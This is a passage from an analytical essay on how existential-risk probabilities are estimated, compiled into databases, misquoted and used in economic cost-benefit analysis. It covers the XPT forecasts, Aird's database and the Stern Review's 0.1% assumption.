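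The ratio between the highest and lowest estimates depends heavily on whose estimates are included. Five of the eight low figures come from Pamlin and Armstrong, who called them placeholders. Without them, the factor for nuclear war would fall from 200 to 10, because the next lowest figure is Ord's 0.1%. Including Grilo's later estimate of about six in a trillion a year would instead raise it to about 17 million.

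### How much individuals disagree

Medians hide most of the disagreement within a group. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analysed the individual answers from the XPT, combining experts and superforecasters. The table converts his yearly rates into totals for 2023 to 2100. One participant in twenty was below the low answer, and one in twenty was above the high answer.

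| Cause of extinction | Low answer | Median | High answer | High divided by low, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 0.001% | 2.2% | 49% | 50,000 |
| Artificial intelligence | 0.00009% | 1% | 37% | 400,000 |
| Nuclear war | 0.0007% | 0.1% | 4% | 6,000 |
| Natural hazards other than disease | 0.000015% | 0.005% | 1% | 70,000 |

By comparison, the experts' median for total risk was only six times the superforecasters'. The table also understates the spread, because Grilo left out answers of exactly zero. Depending on the cause, 3% to 6% of participants gave that answer, and most of them were superforecasters. Grilo thinks nobody can reasonably be that certain, but supposes they meant the risk was extremely low.

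About one participant in twenty put the risk from natural hazards at 1% or more by 2100, which is hard to defend. If the risk had been that high throughout our history, *Homo sapiens* would have had less than a one in 100 billion chance of surviving 200,000 years. Those participants may have thought that modern civilisation is far more fragile, but it seems likelier that 1% was the smallest number that came to mind.

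The widest disagreements concern AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal reports that when the organisers asked AI experts about extinction by 2030, the answers ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate for AI by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest non-zero estimate. In 2021 Thorstad put the risk from AI by 2070 at one in five million, which astonished some readers but wouldn't have placed him among the most sceptical tenth of the superforecasters.

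The organisers also published confidence intervals for the medians, and these look narrow. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed that the top of the superforecasters' interval for total risk was only twice the bottom. Another reader explained that the interval describes uncertainty about the group's median, so it can be narrow even when the members disagree enormously, as long as many of them give answers close to the median.

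### Outcomes, horizons and responses

People who seem to disagree may be answering different questions. In the XPT, the experts' median probability of extinction was about a third of their median for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters' was a ninth. If the end of present civilisation were about as severe as losing a tenth of humanity, the same ratios would turn Rees's 51% into an extinction risk of 6–15%. That is 5 to 12 times MacAskill's figure, whereas the unadjusted 51% is 40 times it.

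Participants may also picture different outcomes even when they are given the same definition. The XPT counted a fall in population to 5,000 as extinction, which would require the deaths of 99.99994% of humanity. In a comment on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), Grilo guesses that many forecasters were thinking of losses between 99% and 99.99%, but even a 99.99% loss would leave 800,000 survivors. He suggests asking about several intermediate levels of loss, so that forecasters have to notice the difference.

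Converting Leslie's estimate from five centuries to one lowers it by a factor of about four. The time horizon matters much more for AI, because few people think the risk is constant over time.

| Extinction caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, median | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| XPT experts, median | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 8 |

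If the risk were constant from year to year, the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 would imply about 0.04% by 2030, which is 400 times the estimate they gave for 2030. The disagreement between the groups shrinks as the forecast period lengthens, so some of it is about when dangerous AI might arrive, which matters less over a longer period.

Assumptions about how humanity will respond have a smaller effect. Ord's business-as-usual estimate is twice his unconditional one. Aird records a similar ratio for Shah, who in 2019 put the risk from AI systems working against humans at about 10% without extra work by longtermists and about 5% with it.

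Differences in questions, definitions and deadlines don't explain the spread within the XPT, where these were the same for everyone and the estimates still differed by factors of thousands.

### Evidence and starting assumptions

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither XPT group changed its estimates much after months of argument over the same background material. Morris writes that the two groups agreed on many of the short-run questions, including some that the organisers had chosen as early signs of danger. If both groups expect the same events by 2030, those events can't show which group is right about 2100.

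Shared evidence does little to narrow the disagreement because it comes from events far smaller than extinction. titotal illustrates this with a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, and extending it to the whole of humanity gives a three in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But the recorded death tolls span about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the trend curved slightly downwards, the probability could be a thousand times lower.

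Millett and Snyder-Beattie also extrapolated from terrorist attacks, but only chemical and biological ones. Their extinction risk of 0.014% a century is more than 20,000 times the equivalent of titotal's figure. Both calculations use real data, so estimates based on data can still differ widely.

Errors also accumulate when people multiply several uncertain steps. Suppose an estimate has five steps, each typically wrong by a factor of three in one direction or the other. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by:

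$$3^{\sqrt{5}} \approx 12$$

If all five errors go the same way, it is wrong by $3^5$, or 243.

Where the evidence runs out, people rely on a starting assumption. One way to choose it is from a reference class, a set of past cases that seem comparable. You could compare advanced AI with earlier inventions, none of which killed everybody, or with the arrival of a more capable species, which has often been bad for the others. Depending on the reference class, the starting probability that AI causes extinction by 2070 can be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in six, a factor of about 1,700.

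In the XPT, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute found. These risks have little evidence in common, so some participants' starting assumptions about how fragile humanity is, or how seriously to take warnings, probably influenced all three estimates. The groups also had different backgrounds. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

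People with different starting points also disagree about who has to justify their number. Ord told an interviewer that experts and the public both gave about a 50% chance of smarter-than-human AI this century, so "the onus would be on the other person" to defend a very different figure. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the XPT forecasts as the default for biological catastrophes and places the burden on anyone who rejects them. Thorstad places it on those who claim the risk is high. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but the three lead to estimates that differ by orders of magnitude.

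titotal thinks a misguided form of humility pushes many estimates up. He imagines asking a friend for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes and answers 5%, because saying 1% would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Ignorance about a subject is a reason to be unsure of your number, but it doesn't make a rare event likely.

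titotal finds the same mistake in an argument about asteroids. Technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one towards it, and a forum post claimed it would be overconfident to put the chance of such misuse this century below one in 10,000. He replies that hardly anybody wants to kill billions of people, that the plot would need dozens or hundreds of helpers, and that hitting the Earth is harder than missing it. These specific reasons make a good case for a very low number, but there are fewer such reasons for technologies that nobody has built.

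### How the question is asked

The wording of a question can matter more than everything above. For the XPT report, the organisers first asked 912 college graduates for the chance of extinction as a percentage. In a follow-up survey, they gave people from the same sample ten example probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president, then asked for the chance of extinction as "1 in X".

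| Median answer | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction by 2100 caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

People often quote the one in 30 million as the result for extinction from any cause, but it is the result for AI.

titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number one has just seen. The examples may have drawn people towards tiny probabilities. But asking for a percentage may be just as misleading, since most percentages in daily life are between 1 and 100, and few people would think of writing 0.00001%. The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

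It also can't show which answer is closer to the truth. Other surveys have found similar percentages. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) found that Americans gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction this century. Participants thought the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing extinction became the highest priority. Perhaps many people write 5% to mean "unlikely" rather than one chance in twenty. Even answers given as percentages vary, however. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier American poll with a median of about 15% for extinction by AI alone, although the most common answer was about 1%.

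Nobody has shown that the question's format influences experts as much as it does the public. A member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect because most experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller effect on experts would matter. If the format changed the experts' answers by a factor of only 100, their 6% could have been 0.06%.

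A questionnaire can also make small probabilities impossible to express. Kestin and Soares offered their Harvard audience seven ranges, the lowest of which was "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)". Someone who thought the risk was 4% and someone who thought it was one in a billion would have ticked the same box.

Breaking a question into steps also changes the answer. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which puts the risk by 2070 at over 10%, warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. If no premise is given more than 90%, the conclusion can't get more than about 53% with six premises, or 35% with ten. But people asked only about the conclusion may overlook how many things have to happen for it to come true.

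titotal's example of the first mistake is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination. Silver had assumed a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won, and Silver had probably gone wrong by neglecting that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next.

### Useless or only imprecise?

titotal concludes that the numbers are uninformative and "more likely to confuse than to elucidate". The usual answer is that people have to make decisions anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the situation with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large trials to draw on when they warned against the launch that destroyed it in 1986. When doing nothing is itself a choice, the paper argues, there is no alternative to rough and contested probabilities.

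This shows that we need to judge the risk, but not that a published number improves our judgement. Whether it does depends partly on how much the decision would change across the range of estimates.

When estimates are combined in a weighted average, differences among the very low ones can have almost no effect. Even a small chance that a much higher estimate is right can matter more than a very low estimate, as *Probing the Improbable* (2008) shows for safety reports. For extinction by 2100, putting 10% weight on the experts' 6% and 90% on one in 15 million gives a combined estimate of 0.6%. Replacing one in 15 million with one in 15 trillion would leave it at 0.6%. The weight on the high estimate matters far more, since lowering it from 10% to 1% would reduce the combined estimate to 0.06%.

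Anyone could raise the result by announcing a bigger number, so the weight given to an estimate has to depend on the reasons behind it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* considers a related worry, that a tiny chance of a big enough disaster could justify prohibiting almost anything, and replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. But sceptics dispute those claims, and the college graduates gave tiny probabilities when the organisers asked for them in a different way.

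Comparisons between hazards may be more reliable than the absolute estimates, because someone who exaggerates every risk equally still ranks them correctly. The 2008 survey, Ord and both groups in the XPT all put the risk from AI above that from nuclear war, by factors between 5 and 100. They disagree about engineered pandemics, which Ord considers 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters' median for engineered pathogens was a seventh of their median for nuclear war. A donor choosing between biosecurity and arms control would reach opposite conclusions from these two sets of estimates, and would learn more from the arguments behind them.

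## The databases of estimates and whether they mislead

Many people first see these estimates in a compiled list. A list makes the numbers easy to compare, but it usually leaves out the details needed to judge whether the comparison is fair. Compilers also make mistakes, which other people then copy.

### From a literature review to a spreadsheet

Between 2017 and 2020, Beard and colleagues collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard for the appendix to their review. To judge the methods, they recorded how each author had arrived at the number. They found that 45% of their sources relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Some claims concern human extinction and others events whose severity the original authors never specified, so readers have to work out separately how bad those events would be.

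Soon after the review appeared, Aird combined its estimates with others from books, interviews and online posts. The main sheet of his database lists estimates of extinction, existential catastrophe and comparable losses. Other sheets hold conditional estimates, estimates of less extreme disasters, and sources he had not yet gone through. He also records whether he has properly read each source. In May 2020, he recorded that he had not done so for five of the eight totals compared in the previous section.

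The database has fewer sources than its number of rows suggests. In a copy of the May 2020 version, the main sheet has about 65 rows, and more than half come from Ord (18 rows), the 2008 Oxford survey, or Pamlin and Armstrong. Ord's 2% estimate for "other" human-made risks appears under both nanotechnology and miscellaneous risks, so anyone who added up the sheet would count it twice.

Anyone can suggest additions or corrections, but Aird has to make them. He last updated his own version on 1 May 2023, so it lacks the results of the XPT, which came out that July, and of the two latest AI Impacts surveys. He writes on the front sheet that he now sees various ways to improve the database, and offers to replace it with a link to a better database if somebody makes one.

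Wikipedia probably has far more readers than either list. In October 2021, its article *Global catastrophic risk* had a table of the hazards in the 2008 survey, followed by seven other estimates. The article quoted Sandberg and Bostrom's advice to take the survey's results "with a grain of salt", but the survey was the only source with its own table.

CSER's web page introducing the review and Aird's database warns researchers not to "blindly repeat these estimates as facts", and advises caution in public because less scrupulous communicators can hijack even responsible coverage. It also calls the expanded database a repository for the "collective judgement" of the people who study existential risk. This description is too generous, because nobody polled the field. The database contains only the numbers that individuals chose to publish and Aird happened to find.

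### How an estimate changes when it enters a list

The most common problem is that a single column mixes estimates of different outcomes. The 2021 version of Wikipedia's list included Leslie's estimate of extinction, Rees's of the collapse of civilisation and Ord's of existential catastrophe. It also included a survey's conditional estimate of what would happen if human-level AI arrived. The list's introduction included a note that the outcomes varied, but a reader who skips to the numbers will still see 30%, 50% and one in six as competing estimates of the same outcome.

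Compilers can also lose an estimate's time horizon. In their appendix, Beard, Rowe and Fox record that the 2008 survey gave no time frame for its estimates of individual hazards. Aird suspected this was a mistake, and he was right, because the survey asked about disasters before 2100. Its 5% for superintelligent AI is therefore equivalent to 5.4% a century. A reader who guessed a horizon of five centuries would have got about 1% a century.

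Sometimes the original source is unclear. Peter McIntyre of 80,000 Hours wrote about the chance of a significant nuclear war in the next 200 years, although the organisation usually considers the next 100. Aird couldn't tell whether the 200 was a typo. He multiplied McIntyre's figures to get a loss of 0.6–6% of humanity's future potential. If the 200 is right, the upper figure is about 3% a century.

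A list can also present an assumption as an estimate. Beard and colleagues include the Stern Review's extinction risk of 0.1% a year among individual judgements of the overall probability of extinction, alongside Rees's. The review had assumed that figure to choose a discount rate. The 2020 copy of Aird's database leaves the number out, with a note that it was "not actually meant as an estimate". This was sensible, because the figure converts to 9.5% a century, which falls between MacAskill's total and Ord's and would look like a moderate expert's considered opinion.

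Converting estimates between time periods introduces other errors. In 2021, Wikipedia described Leslie's 30% over five centuries as "equivalent to around 9% per century". The correct figure is 6.9%, and a risk of 9% in each of five centuries would compound to 38%. Editors have since removed the error.

A worse error, which still appears in online lists in 2026, is to multiply the risk for one century by the number of centuries. This turns a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 into a 100% chance by 2500. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, the chance over five centuries would be 67%.

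Numbers can also change when one compiler copies from another. In the 2020 copy of his database, Aird gives 0.5% for Pamlin and Armstrong's category of unknown risks, five times the 0.1% in their own report. Aird took his description of the entry from the appendix to the review and notes that he hadn't properly read the original, so the error could have arisen in either the review or his database.

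Live forecasts cause a milder version of the same problem, because a list of what forecasters "currently" think goes out of date when they change their minds. Aird lists a Metaculus median of 1%, which dates from July 2019. By October 2021, Wikipedia gave the median as 3%, and in August 2026 it was 2%.

### Estimators who have read each other

Aird warns that the estimates in his database are unlikely to be independent, because many of the people who made them had probably seen one another's numbers or talked to one another at length.

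Suppose three people privately put a risk at 20%, 2% and 2%, an average of 8%. The most worried person publishes first. The other two respect that person and move halfway towards 20%, so each publishes 11%. The published figures average 14% and are much closer together than the private ones. Somebody who saw them in a table might take the agreement as confirmation, although it came from one person influencing the others.

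This matters more because most entries in most lists don't indicate whether the estimate already allows for other people's opinions. Shah's estimate of about 5% for AI is an exception, since Aird notes that Shah described it as his view before updating on what others believed. Hinton has put the risk from AI at over 50% as his own impression, and at 10–20% after taking other people's views into account, which probably explains why different lists of p(doom) give such different figures for him. His independent impression is better for averaging, because other people's opinions will enter the average through their own estimates, but 10–20% is a better guide to what he actually expects.

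### What the average of eight totals means

The 2020 copy of Aird's database includes columns that convert eight estimates of total risk to a one-century period and average them. It isn't clear who added these columns. The mean is 18.2% and the median is 17.6%, both close to Ord's one in six.

The table shows how much the 18.2% figure depends on choices unrelated to the level of existential risk, so quoting it as the average expert estimate of that risk could mislead. Only the first two rows appear in the copy.

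| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of all eight | 18.2% |
| Median of all eight | 17.6% |
| Arithmetic mean without Rees | 13.5% |
| Geometric mean of all eight | 10.0% |
| Arithmetic mean of the five estimates of extinction | 15.3% |
| Arithmetic mean of the two estimates of existential catastrophe | 9.1% |

As with the surveys of AI researchers, the arithmetic mean would be the right probability for someone who trusted all eight estimates equally, but only if they were for the same event. They are for three different outcomes, so the 18.2% isn't the probability of any event. In the last two rows of the table, the average for extinction is higher than the average for existential catastrophe because different people estimated each. Extinction can't be the more likely of the two, since it is one kind of existential catastrophe.

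Rees's 51% has the largest effect on the mean, making up over a third of the sum. But he was estimating the chance that present civilisation would end, and he gave only a lower bound, which the copy treats as his best guess. If his best guess had been 80%, the mean would rise from 18.2% to 21.8%.

For eight probabilities, the geometric mean is:

$$(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_8)^{1/8}$$

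The geometric mean reduces Rees's influence but increases that of anyone with a very low estimate. Adding the 0.05% a century that follows from Gott's rule would lower the arithmetic mean only from 18.2% to 16.2%, but the geometric mean from 10.0% to 5.6%. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero. The geometric mean is a reasonable summary of opinions that differ by orders of magnitude, but it isn't the probability you should hold if you think each person is equally likely to be right.

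Agreement between averages can be accidental too. Leslie, Simpson and Wells all used the doomsday argument, so a reader who rejects that argument should remove their three estimates. The mean of the remaining five is still 18.2%, but only because the three removed also average 18.2%. The unchanged mean is therefore not evidence that the result is robust.

The mean also depends on what the copy leaves out. In 2017, 80,000 Hours put the risk of extinction in the next century at probably 3% or more. This estimate already covered a century, but the person who added the columns entered a question mark for its horizon, so the formula returned an error and the mean excluded it. Including it at 3% would lower the mean to 16.5%. Adding the XPT medians, about 7.6% a century for experts and 1.3% for superforecasters, to the original eight estimates would instead lower the mean to 15.5%.

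The copy has a column of "subjective" weights for the quality of the estimates, with 10 for the 2008 survey, 3 for Metaculus and 1 for everyone else, but the calculation of the mean doesn't use it. With these weights, the mean would be 17.5%, and the survey would account for more than three-fifths of that figure. The survey included more people than an estimate by one person does, but nobody knows how many, and the weight of 10 has no stated basis.

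Beard and colleagues describe a better way to choose weights, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke. He asks experts test questions whose answers he knows or can soon find out, and gives more weight to those who answer well. Several studies have found that this beats simple averaging. But nobody can test how accurately a person predicts extinction, and in the XPT, people who scored better on short-range questions were not consistently more or less worried about it.

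### The case for compiling them anyway

Aird compiled his database because he thought people were already relying on too few numbers. The 2008 survey was small and informal, yet he kept seeing it quoted twelve years later, and he believes it influenced his own choice of career. He expected Ord's estimates to become just as dominant. He hoped that many different numbers would anchor readers in different directions, so that the effects would roughly cancel out. Large disagreements would also become obvious, which would discourage anyone from trusting a single source.

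This is a good argument for showing several estimates instead of one. A reader who knows only Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics will think differently about it after seeing Fodor's 0.0002%, even though Fodor's figure covers only extinction. Hiding the numbers wouldn't protect anybody, because people would keep quoting the most famous ones.

But anchors cancel out only if the published estimates lie on both sides of the truth. People who think extinction very unlikely rarely publish a total. The lowest of the eight converted totals is 1.25% a century, whereas one in twenty XPT participants put the risk of extinction by 2100 below 0.001%. The list includes no views like theirs, so every anchor in it would pull a strong sceptic's estimate upwards.

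Aird offered a partial remedy. As CSER mentions, he made a separate spreadsheet for people to enter their own estimates, and he put it ahead of the database in his announcement so that they could fill it in first. This gives them a record of what they thought before the other numbers influenced them. Aird acknowledges that it works less well for people who have already read Ord.

How people fill in such a sheet also matters. Beard and colleagues point out that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few people who publish existential risk estimates report having had any. They also recommend techniques that make a judgement easier to check. An estimator can divide the risk into mutually exclusive threats and judge each one, or state how far each piece of evidence supports survival and how far it supports extinction, without making the two add up to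 100%. For example, evidence that humans adapt well to new environments might give 30% support to surviving the next thousand years and 10% to not surviving, leaving 60% open. Other people can then accept the evidence about adaptation and reject the rest.

### Better methods cost more

Beard and colleagues rated ten methods from very low to high on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence, and uncertainty is how well it handles what is unknown. Utility is how much the results help with decisions and communication, and accessibility is how easily a small research group can apply the method. The table gives their ratings for seven methods. The other three are structured ways of combining opinions, including the Delphi technique, which Beard and colleagues think researchers should use more.

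| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Utility | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument and similar reasoning | Very low | Very low | Very low | High |
| Simple models and extrapolation from records | Low | Low | Low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | Low | High |
| Averages of expert opinion | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
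| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Medium | Low |
| Adapted scientific models | High | High | High | Very low |

A Bayesian network is like a fault tree but also allows causes to affect one another. Beard and colleagues found no study that had used one to estimate existential risk directly. Adapted scientific models include climate models modified to study extreme warming.

Baum replied to the review in 2020 and explained his main points in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He noticed that methods rated well for rigour, uncertainty and utility tended to rate badly for accessibility, and the table supports this. The pattern helps explain why the databases contain so many personal guesses. A philosopher can produce one in an afternoon, while a good model needs specialists, time and money. However, the ratings are the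 informal judgements of three people, so they can't show exactly how much each extra month of work would improve an estimate.

In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accept that there is a trade-off between how rigorous an estimate is and how easy it is to produce, but argue that researchers could easily improve on both. That seems right for individual judgements, since writing down one's assumptions takes little effort and makes an estimate more rigorous. Someone choosing between the best possible guess and the best possible model does face the trade-off, but many published guesses are well short of the best possible guess.

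Baum's second point concerns severity. An event counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is worse than some threshold, which Beard and colleagues set at the collapse of civilisation and other authors set at extinction. An estimate therefore has to cover both how likely an event is and how severe it might be. Beard and colleagues acknowledge that their review deals mainly with likelihood. They reply that terms such as "existential catastrophe" can involve value judgements as well as facts such as death tolls. People can agree on every fact about a permanent dictatorship, for example, and still disagree about whether it has ruined humanity's future. Recording severity would improve any database, but it couldn't settle such disagreements.

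They also differ about when anyone needs the numbers. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute page, Baum thinks measuring a risk matters mainly when the result could change a decision. If an action reduces a risk and has no downside, people should take it whether the risk is 1% or 0.001%. He adds that decision-makers often care less about the final number than about what they can learn from the analysis behind it. For instance, a fault tree can show them which safeguard to strengthen, which they couldn't learn from a percentage in a spreadsheet.

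Beard and colleagues had argued in their review that setting priorities and weighing one risk against another both require quantified risks. A new vaccine technique might make natural pandemics less dangerous and engineered ones more so, and deciding whether to support it requires some idea of how large both effects are. Few actions are free of downsides, if only because the money could have gone elsewhere. But Baum's advice is still useful to people who compile or consult databases. Before looking for a more precise estimate, they should ask what they would do differently if the estimate were ten times higher or lower.

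In their reply, Beard and colleagues stress that the appropriate kind of claim depends on the context. A rough figure may be good enough to start a discussion among researchers but far too weak to justify spending a billion dollars. Databases remove that context. Aird preserves Christiano's remark that he made up his 10% for AI, but only in a notes column, so anyone who copies just the percentage will lose it.

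### What a compilation is good for

A compilation works well as an index. Someone who wants to quote Leslie or Simpson can use it to find the original and check the estimate's outcome, time horizon and any conditions. This takes a few minutes and would have caught most of the errors described above. A compilation can also show that other serious estimates disagree with a famous one, as long as readers don't decide between them by counting the rows on each side.

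Lists are more informative when they separate an estimate into steps. Aird records that Ord reached his 0.1% for nuclear war from a 5% chance of a full-scale war in the next century and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. The sheet of conditional estimates also has a figure from Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 study of nuclear winter. Oman estimated a chance of between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 that nobody would survive his study's most severe scenario, with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere. Aird believes, but isn't certain, that this figure assumes the war has already happened.

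If he is right, Oman's probability is 200 to 2,000 times lower than Ord's 2%. The two may not disagree, because Ord also counts a collapse from which the survivors never recover. But if Oman's figure is roughly correct, extinction by nuclear winter can account for very little of Ord's 2%, and nearly all of it must come from permanent collapse or from extinction by some other effect of war. Evidence on how societies recover from disasters is therefore the main test of Ord's estimate.

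## How economists and governments use the numbers

Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction needs some idea of how likely it is. Economists usually use a published probability or assume one. The best-known figure in economics, the Stern Review's 0.1% a year, was an assumption that others later used as an estimate.

### The Stern Review's 0.1%

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government. Cutting emissions costs money now and prevents damage over centuries, so his conclusions depended on the discount rate, which is how much less a benefit counts for each year of delay. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) sets out the British Treasury's formula for public projects:

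$$r = \delta + L + \mu g$$

Here $\delta$ is pure impatience, $L$ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the benefits, $g$ is the growth of consumption, and $\mu$ is how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer.

Stern thought it wrong to count people less merely because they live later, so he discounted future welfare only for the chance that humanity will be extinct by then. Preventing a flood in 2106 helps nobody if humanity has already died out. With a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, the chance that humanity survives 100 years is $0.999^{100}$, or 90.5%, so welfare in 100 years gets a weight of 90.5%.

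For this purpose, the exact figure hardly mattered. Halving it from 0.1% to 0.05% a year would have raised the weight on welfare a century ahead only from 90.5% to 95%. Stern's critic William Nordhaus discounted future welfare by 1.5% a year, which gives a weight of 22%. But as estimates of extinction risk, 0.1% and 0.05% are very different. Stern himself said that nearly 10% a century seems high, and that it would be remarkable for humanity to have lasted this long if the risk had always been so large.

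The Treasury's own discount rate of 3.5% includes 1% for $L$. That figure isn't an estimate of extinction risk either, because the catastrophes it covers include wars, natural disasters and inventions that make a project obsolete. If it were, it would imply a 63% chance of extinction over a century.

### From assumption to headline

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues for the Global Challenges Foundation, said that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. The report called this figure an estimate in a full-page quotation. It added that if the figure was correct, a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

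The Atlantic built an article around the comparison, using the American rate of one crash death per 9,395 people a year, which makes extinction about nine times as likely. The report's "five times" may come from the worldwide rate, then about 17 road deaths per 100,000 people, which gives a ratio of nearly six. *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes* (Geier, 2016), an article for Fortune, also wrongly converts an American's one in 120 lifetime chance of dying in a crash to 1.2% instead of about 0.8%.

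*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), by the risk communication adviser Peter Sandman, describes what happened next. A critic on Tumblr pointed out that Stern had never offered 0.1% as an empirical estimate. The report's writers agreed, published a correction that linked to the critic, and got The Atlantic to change its article. The magazine's correction note then gave the assumption as a ".01 chance" a year, which is ten times too high.

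The correction didn't reach everyone who had seen the claim. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reported the comparison and then the mistake. The Irish Times' *Apocalypse soon?* presents 0.1–0.2% a year and 9.5% a century as estimates and includes the car crash comparison. Sandman recalls a similar case from 2004, when an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put assumptions about a mild influenza pandemic into a program and got 2 to 7.4 million deaths. The media reported this as the agency's prediction for bird flu.

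The comparison would have held with some actual estimates but not others. The XPT superforecasters' 1% by 2100 averages 0.013% a year, slightly above an American's yearly risk of dying in a road crash, and the experts' 6% averages about seven times the crash risk. The college graduates who answered one in 15 million implied a yearly risk more than 100,000 times lower than the crash risk.

### What a government should pay

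Richard Posner, an American judge, was among the first to apply cost-benefit analysis to extinction, including the risk from particle colliders, in *Catastrophe* (2004). He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which he considered conservative. A one in ten million chance of extinction each year would then have an expected cost of $60 million a year, which is substantial relative to a physics laboratory's budget.

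Jason Matheny (2007) considered a $20 billion programme to detect and deflect asteroids. He assumed that it would halve a one in a million chance of extinction this century, and that humanity would otherwise last for 1.6 million years with a population of ten billion. The expected gain is:

$$10^{10} \times 1.6\times10^{6} \times 0.5\times10^{-6} = 8\times10^{9} \text{ life-years}$$

Each life-year therefore costs $2.50. Almost all of those years belong to people not yet born. Counting only the next hundred years reduces the gain to 500,000 life-years and raises the cost to $40,000 per life-year, a price many governments would still accept for a medical treatment.

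Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think governments should rely on the second kind of calculation, ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the benefits to today's citizens. They argue that it already implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. If future generations count fully, they argue, almost any sacrifice by people alive today becomes worthwhile, and voters in a democracy haven't agreed to that.

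Such analyses use the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people pay to avoid small risks. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2023 was $13.2 million. At that value, 100,000 people would each pay $132 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of death, or $13.2 million in total to prevent one expected death.

The table shows what cutting the yearly risk of extinction by a tenth would be worth to the 335 million residents of the United States.

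| Risk per century | Risk per year | Expected American deaths prevented per year | Value per year | Value per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010% | 3,400 | $44 billion | $133 |
| 17% | 0.19% | 62,000 | $820 billion | $2,460 |

The programme's value rises almost in proportion to the risk. At 17%, about Ord's total, the programme would be worth roughly as much as the American defence budget, if every catastrophe in that total is treated as an extinction. At the college graduates' estimate of one in 15 million by 2100, it would be worth about $400,000 a year.

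Whether the risk is 1% or 17%, though, the United States should be willing to pay tens of billions of dollars a year for such a programme, even if it ignores foreigners and future generations. It may be harder to know whether any programme could reduce the risk by a tenth. If a government spent $44 billion and reduced a 1% risk by only a thousandth, the benefits would be worth about one cent for each dollar spent.

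*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), by economists at National Chung-Hsing University in Taiwan, reviews this field. It cites a count of about ten studies of global catastrophic or existential risk published in 2010 and about 150 in 2023. Most cost-benefit studies still deal with a single hazard. One 2025 study estimated Australia's losses at $4.45 billion from pandemic risk and $3.58 billion from the risk of nuclear war.

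The Taiwanese economists instead estimate the benefit of halving the combined human-made risk over the next hundred years. They find it substantial across a range of risk they consider plausible. They don't discount future lives in their main calculation, and the benefit is smaller when they do.

For the total natural risk of extinction, they also borrow a limit that doesn't fit their calculation, Tegmark and Bostrom's one in a billion a year. They notice that this is lower than published estimates for asteroids alone, about one in 100 million, and treat the conflict as ordinary imprecision. A better explanation is that Tegmark and Bostrom considered disasters that would leave a planet lifeless, such as vacuum collapse, whereas an asteroid too small to do that could still kill all humans. The tightest limit from the survival of our genus, one in 870,000 a year, is more than 1,000 times higher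 than the limit they use.

### Growth against extinction

AI complicates these calculations because it might make everybody rich as well as might kill everybody. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, examined this trade-off in 2024. In one example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction. He found that if people value each doubling of their income equally, they should use the technology for about 40 years and then stop. By then they would be about 55 times richer but would have run a one in three risk of extinction.

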